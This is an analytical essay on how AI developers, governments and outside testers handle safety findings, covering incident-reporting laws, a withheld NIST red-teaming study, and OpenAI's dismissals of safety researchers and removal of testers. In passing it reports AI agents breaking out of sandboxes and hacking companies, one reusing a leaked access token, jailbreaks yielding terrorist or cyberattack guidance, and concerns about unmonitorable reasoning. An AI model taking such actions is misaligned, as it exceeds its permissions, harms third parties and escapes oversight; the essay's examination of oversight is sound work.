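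The institute took longer than Irregular to warn OpenAI, telling it on 3 August, six days after discovering the problem. Only two of the 19 actions involved an OpenAI model. Another company's incident had helped cause one of them, because the model reused an access token that the other company's agent had left in public. The institute was much more open with the public than Irregular. According to The Record, it published a technical report that named the models, counted the incidents and said when it detected them. It also notified the people and platforms affected and committed to an independent review.

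Governments can also withhold findings. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways around the safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups if asked in certain languages. Other systems revealed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks.

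NIST had not published the report when The Decoder wrote about it in 2025. Several people told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the explanation rests mostly on anonymous sources. NIST did publish a report on what appears to be a different exercise in the same programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for testing.

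Company representatives attended the Arlington exercise, so the developers whose systems failed could have learned about the problems there. The companies that had built products on Llama probably did not, and neither did developers of other models that might have the same weakness in those languages. NIST could have notified them privately without publishing the report. The exercise also found that some categories in NIST's risk framework were too vague to be useful, which others who relied on it would have wanted to know.

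Governments may need to warn each other about some incidents. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to work with China on a system for disclosing potentially serious AI incidents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Each government would presumably worry about revealing what its country's best models can do, much as companies do now.

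### Which incidents developers must report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

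New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it takes effect too late to cover the incidents of 2026.

SB 53 probably did not require the break-ins at several companies during Irregular's tests to be reported to the state. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage appears to have been far below the law's threshold of $1 billion. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done.

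These reports go to the state rather than to victims or other developers. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual anonymized summary of the incidents. The summary may help other developers spot a pattern, but it would come too late to help a company whose passwords have been stolen.

Neither law requires outside testers to report anything, although they may use California's channel for the public. If a developer decides that an incident doesn't qualify and the tester disagrees, the tester has no statutory duty to report it that would override the NDA. A contract could create such a duty, for example by requiring the tester to report any break-in to the victim and the developer at the same time, within 24 hours.

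## When removing a tester is justified

A developer needs some way to remove testers. Nobody would expect it to keep sending new models to a tester who had sold a model's design to a competitor. Labenz's case is less clear, because he consulted friends in private and was trying to bring a concern to the right person. OpenAI faced the reverse situation in autumn 2026, when it dismissed three of its own safety researchers, partly over how they had communicated with outside testers.

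### The argument for removal

The argument has four premises:

1. The tester accepted a duty to keep certain information secret.
2. The tester's conduct broke that duty.
3. The breach destroyed the trust that access requires.
4. Removal is a proportionate response.

A tester can dispute the first premise if the rule was unclear. Someone who agrees not to discuss a model may think of journalists and competitors, not of a lawyer or a former professor. The company wrote the rule, or chose not to write one, so it seems unfair to penalize the tester for the ambiguity. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the side that drafted it for a similar reason. The company can reply that no list of rules covers everything and that a tester who is unsure should ask. That reply is good if the tester had strong hints, and Labenz admits he knew OpenAI did not want him to talk about GPT-4,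 but it is poor if the tester announced a plan to take the matter further and the staff raised no objection.

The best objection to the second premise is that the tester had no working channel. A promise of secrecy presumably assumes that the company will deal with dangers itself, so a tester who can't reach anyone with the power to act has some excuse for looking elsewhere. Companies can answer that the staff who run the programme are the channel, and that testers shouldn't treat a decision they dislike as a failure to decide. But this answer works only if the staff make a decision. If they just thank the tester for the feedback, the tester can't tell whether anyone has considered it. Even so, a missing channel excuses only the steps needed to replace it. It might excuse asking a friend for an introduction to a director, but not describing the model to a dozen people.

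Testers can dispute the third premise by arguing that the company hasn't shown any harm. If the information went no further than one discreet adviser, it is hard to say what the company lost. The company can reply that trust concerns what the tester will do next. A bank that catches a cashier borrowing from the till can act before the cashier fails to return any money. There may also have been other conversations the company doesn't know about. This reply is convincing when the tester hid the conversation, but less so when the tester warned the staff beforehand, because they then have some evidence that the tester will be open with them next time.

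Even after a real breach, the company could take a milder step than removal. It could remind the tester of the rule in writing, ask what they revealed and to whom, or restrict them to a less sensitive version of the model. For a first breach that hasn't spread, a warning will often protect the secret better than removal. Removal stops the tester from learning more, but it can't take back what they already know, and it ends one of their main reasons for staying on good terms with the company. Labenz considered going to the press again after OpenAI removed him. A company may still object that half-trusted testers are of little use, because the most valuable tests need the most sensitive access.

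If a tester seems to be passing on secrets right now, the company should suspend access immediately. It can restore access if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

American law mostly allows a company to withdraw an outside tester's access for any reason, so a company could also argue that access is a favour and that it needs no justification for ending it. But developers cite outside tests as evidence that their models are safe, and that evidence is much weaker if a tester who finds too many problems can lose access without explanation.

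### Dismissal, removal and quiet non-renewal

A dismissed employee loses a salary and perhaps shares in the company, but usually has some protection under employment law. Employees also see far more than most testers do, so a company has more to fear from an employee it no longer trusts.

Removal ends an outside tester's access before the work is finished. This may hurt the public more than the tester, who may lose little or no money. The tester's remaining experiments never happen, and a half-finished project is hard to write up.

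In quiet non-renewal, the company lets an agreement run out and doesn't offer another. This is the hardest of the three to judge because the company doesn't have to accuse the tester of anything, and outsiders may not notice that the tester has gone. The reason can be innocent, such as a limited budget or a better-qualified replacement. A company can also use the possibility of non-renewal as a threat, which is how Labenz took the staff's remarks about renewing METR's access.

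A company could make non-renewal fairer by publishing its criteria for renewing agreements and by announcing when and why a tester's work ends. Testers could help by publishing the planned end date when the work starts.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

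The fullest account of the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* report from late October, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It describes disagreement inside OpenAI about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. Korbak says he communicated with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research scientist who joined the inquiry as a METR contractor, on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically after a set time.

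Greenblatt was also campaigning about model design. Investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack by reading the agents' chains of thought, but some newer designs let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes information back from later layers to earlier ones before it writes the next word. This seems to make the model more capable but may also make its reasoning harder to monitor.

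Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such a shift. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he shared it with Greenblatt, leaving out the company's secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

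On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the technique behind Astra. Within weeks, OpenAI told its employees that it was investigating the leak.

### The phones and the 2 p.m. meetings

In September, OpenAI's security team called several employees into meetings and asked three of them, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the team named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. When the team examined the phones, they saw that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages for those chats.

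A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, gives the same date for the dismissals.

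Each of the three remembers a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. He later described the charge as dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email.

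OpenAI's public explanation was more general. On 1 October it said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. In a 9 October statement, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, it referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

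The company has consistently denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, which implies that it considers these cases more serious.

### The researchers' denials and open letter

All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and they deny being the source of The Information's story. Greenblatt also denies being the source, and says he never shares confidential information with reporters. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, but has since hired him.

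Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not, and her phone showed the executive's messages mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive within minutes and did not share its contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection to Wang's conduct unexplained.

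On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that the company had improvised its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation because nobody had dealt with such an incident before. Korbak believed he was following the policies and norms of the time. According to extracts in the Financial Express, Balesni had checked with his managers throughout and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

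They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted their more specific request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, though Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

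### What is agreed, alleged and unknown

| Subject | Agreed | Alleged or disputed | Unknown to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with outsiders | Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job, and used Signal with Greenblatt | Whether any of the three passed on confidential information | What the deleted messages contained |
| The Information's story | OpenAI investigated it as a leak and questioned the three | OpenAI reportedly suspected Greenblatt; he and the three deny any part in it | Who the source was |
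| The rules | OpenAI had policies on sensitive information | OpenAI calls them clear; the three say the lines were shifting | The wording that applied to Signal and to METR |
| Wang's email access | She had access to an executive's inbox | Wang says she opened one sensitive email by accident | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access |
| The reason for dismissal | OpenAI dismissed all three after the same investigation | The three believe OpenAI punished them for safety work; OpenAI denies it | The "significant breach of trust" |

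The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking if, as Korbak says, they are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, because many innocent people would use them too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an employee leaked, that every leaker uses disappearing messages, and that half of innocent employees do too. Finding them on that employee's phone then raises the chance of guilt only to about 10% (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5)). These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI would need other evidence to justify dismissing someone for leaking.

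Deleting messages could still breach the rules, even if the person leaked nothing. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in a record of what its employees told an outside investigator, and the disappearing-message feature destroyed part of that record, along with evidence that could have cleared the researchers. An outside tester who uses disappearing messages to consult a friend takes the same risk.

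Rob Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and different for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. The timing doesn't prove much, because a company that has finished an investigation might hold simultaneous meetings so that nobody can warn the others, and three people can break different rules. The secrecy about the reasons is more troubling. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may be unable to describe a leak without confirming what leaked. But neither concern prevents it from giving each researcher a written explanation in confidence. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly.

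OpenAI's denial of retaliation has some support. The researchers wrote that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July calling for the industry to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. OpenAI isn't known to have dismissed the rest, so signing cannot have been enough to get someone fired. Still, the three fired researchers were unusually prominent critics, and a company could discourage the others without dismissing hundreds of people.

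In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), Constantin reports that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the case on 29 October. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

The letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", but their own account doesn't fit that description well. They say they worked with an organisation that OpenAI had invited in, kept its secrets, and raised their concerns with its managers and directors. If that is true, OpenAI dismissed people who had stayed within its usual channels. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him wishes the dismissals had just come from a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of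 sleep.

The dismissals matter to outside testers because employees may now tell them less. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worried that employees would not tell auditors what was really happening. Korbak and Wang both have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. But as Understanding AI points out, the remaining employees can't check OpenAI's account, and a company that had retaliated would have strong reason to deny it.

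The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and METR became one of its embedded assessors in November. The assessors' terms meet part of the request for clearer rules. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo Research, for example, must keep a record of formal conversations and work on OpenAI's computers, so an assessor in that position would know not to move such a conversation to Signal.

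### Aschenbrenner's shared document

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner had worked on controlling future AI systems. Silicon UK wrote that the decision followed an internal investigation, but that it was not clear what OpenAI thought the two had leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and research secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board. According to a summary in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so. Before his dismissal, investigators asked him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

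By his account, the leak that OpenAI cited was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment about six months earlier. He says this was normal practice and that he had first checked the document for sensitive material. When he asked what was confidential in it, he says, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

This was a form of consultation, with the same weakness as Balesni's sharing of his proposal. Both men say they removed the sensitive parts, but an author may not know which details a competitor would find useful, so a company can reasonably want a second person to check. If the line about timing was the worst thing in Aschenbrenner's document, though, a reminder to have such documents checked in future would probably have been enough.

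Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that it dismissed him, instead of giving him a warning, because of the security memo. If so, the company punished him more severely because he had gone to its own board. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. OpenAI has not published any record of the meeting that could resolve the conflict between the two accounts.

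### The artists who opened Sora to the public

The conduct is much clearer in the case of Sora, OpenAI's video-generating model. In 2024 OpenAI gave several hundred artists free access before the public release. On 26 November, some of them put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora using the artists' access. The artists were giving product feedback rather than testing for dangers, but they had the same kind of privileged access as other outside testers.

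In an open letter, the artists complained that OpenAI was using them for unpaid testing and publicity. They wrote that the company had to approve every video before they could share it, and that only a few of them would get the chance to have their work screened. They said they did not oppose the use of AI in art. OpenAI responded that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool.

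According to the artists, OpenAI shut off early access for everyone in the artist programme after about three hours. It released Sora to paying customers less than two weeks later.

The artists had a reasonable complaint about unpaid work, but it doesn't justify what they did. They could have left the programme and published the same letter. Instead they let strangers use an unreleased model that could produce realistic fake videos, and OpenAI could not know who was using it or for what. Nothing milder than removing access would have stopped this while it was happening. Once OpenAI could tell which artists had taken no part in the protest, it had less reason to keep them out.

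### Six tests of fairness

A company that wants to show a removal was fair can check each premise of the argument against evidence. The first is that the tester knew the rule beforehand. A short list of examples would help more than a broad ban on disclosure "to others", because the difficult cases involve lawyers, colleagues and directors rather than newspapers.

Before deciding whether a tester broke the rule, the company should give the tester written reasons and a chance to reply. The reasons need to identify the conduct and the rule, even if they leave out the secret. Putting them in writing also stops the company from changing its explanation later. The tester may be able to correct a mistake, for instance by producing an email in which a manager authorised a conversation. Balesni says OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt, which the company could check.

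The third premise needs evidence of harm, or at least of a specific risk. The company might show that a secret reached a competitor, or that the tester lied about a conversation or shared a dangerous prompt. An embarrassing conversation shouldn't be enough. Someone the tester has not criticised should weigh the evidence, because people tend to distrust their critics. This could be a member of a board safety committee or a manager from another department.

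A proportionate response also treats critics and supporters alike. Suppose two testers each describe an unreleased model to three friends. One tester does it out of fear of the model and the other out of enthusiasm. In both cases, the company knows equally little about where the information will go next. If it removes the critic but sends the enthusiast a friendly reminder, it is punishing the criticism.

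These tests need not take long. A company can suspend a tester in a minute, send a one-page explanation the next day and decide within a week.

| Test | Labenz, removed in 2022 | Aschenbrenner, dismissed in 2024 | Sora artists, suspended in 2024 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, dismissed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule known beforehand | Partly: he knew OpenAI wanted secrecy, but says he signed no NDA | Disputed: he says sharing such documents was normal | Probably: the artists knew OpenAI had to approve what they shared | Disputed: the policies are not public |
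| Written reasons | Not from the red-team staff, as far as is known; the director's note mentioned "indiscretions" | Not known | A public statement; any private notice is not known | No, according to the three |
| Evidence of harm | None made public | None made public | Strangers used an unreleased model | None made public |
| Critics and supporters treated alike | Not known | No, if his account of the memo is right; OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure | Yes: everyone lost access, including those who had not protested | Not known; OpenAI also questioned other employees |
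| Decision-maker not criticised by the tester | Apparently not: staff whose work he had criticised told him | Not known | Not known; the protest was against the company as a whole | Not known; the head of safety told Korbak |
| Chance to reply | Only after the decision, on the call | Investigators interviewed him first | No, but the breach was still going on | Partly: security staff questioned them, but Korbak says he never heard the details |

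Only the Sora suspension clearly passes the most important tests. The breach was public and continuing, and OpenAI's response stopped it. The artists had no chance to reply first, but that matters little when the only question is whether to stop a breach that is still happening.

OpenAI had good reason to act when it learned that Labenz was describing GPT-4 to outsiders, but on the available evidence it had better options than removing him. It could have told him to stop, asked whom he had consulted, and arranged for him to speak to a director. If he had kept talking to outsiders after that, removing him would have been easy to defend.

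Aschenbrenner's dismissal looks unfair if his account is accurate, mainly because of the remark about the memo. But he is the main source for that account and gave it after losing his job, so the remark is not established.

It is too early to say whether OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Most people would probably accept a dismissal if OpenAI can show that the person gave Greenblatt the details of Astra's design, but not if its main evidence was a setting in a messaging app. The procedure is easier to judge, because the week between the phone searches and the dismissals gave OpenAI enough time to write down what each person had done wrong and let them respond.

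### A critic who still has access

A dispute over its embedded assessors has already given OpenAI a new occasion to apply such tests. In early December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving the assessors the access it had promised. According to Infobae, Meinke said the company had taken the whole assessment to cover one part of a single model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks. He added that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

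Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The safety group Nightingale thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Meinke criticised the terms of access and isn't known to have revealed anything about a model. The second premise of the argument for removal would therefore be false unless Apollo had agreed not to discuss those terms. Apollo itself had published many of them in November. As of 5 December, there was no report that OpenAI had removed Apollo. The four-month assessment should end around March 2027, and OpenAI could then decline to renew it without giving a reason.
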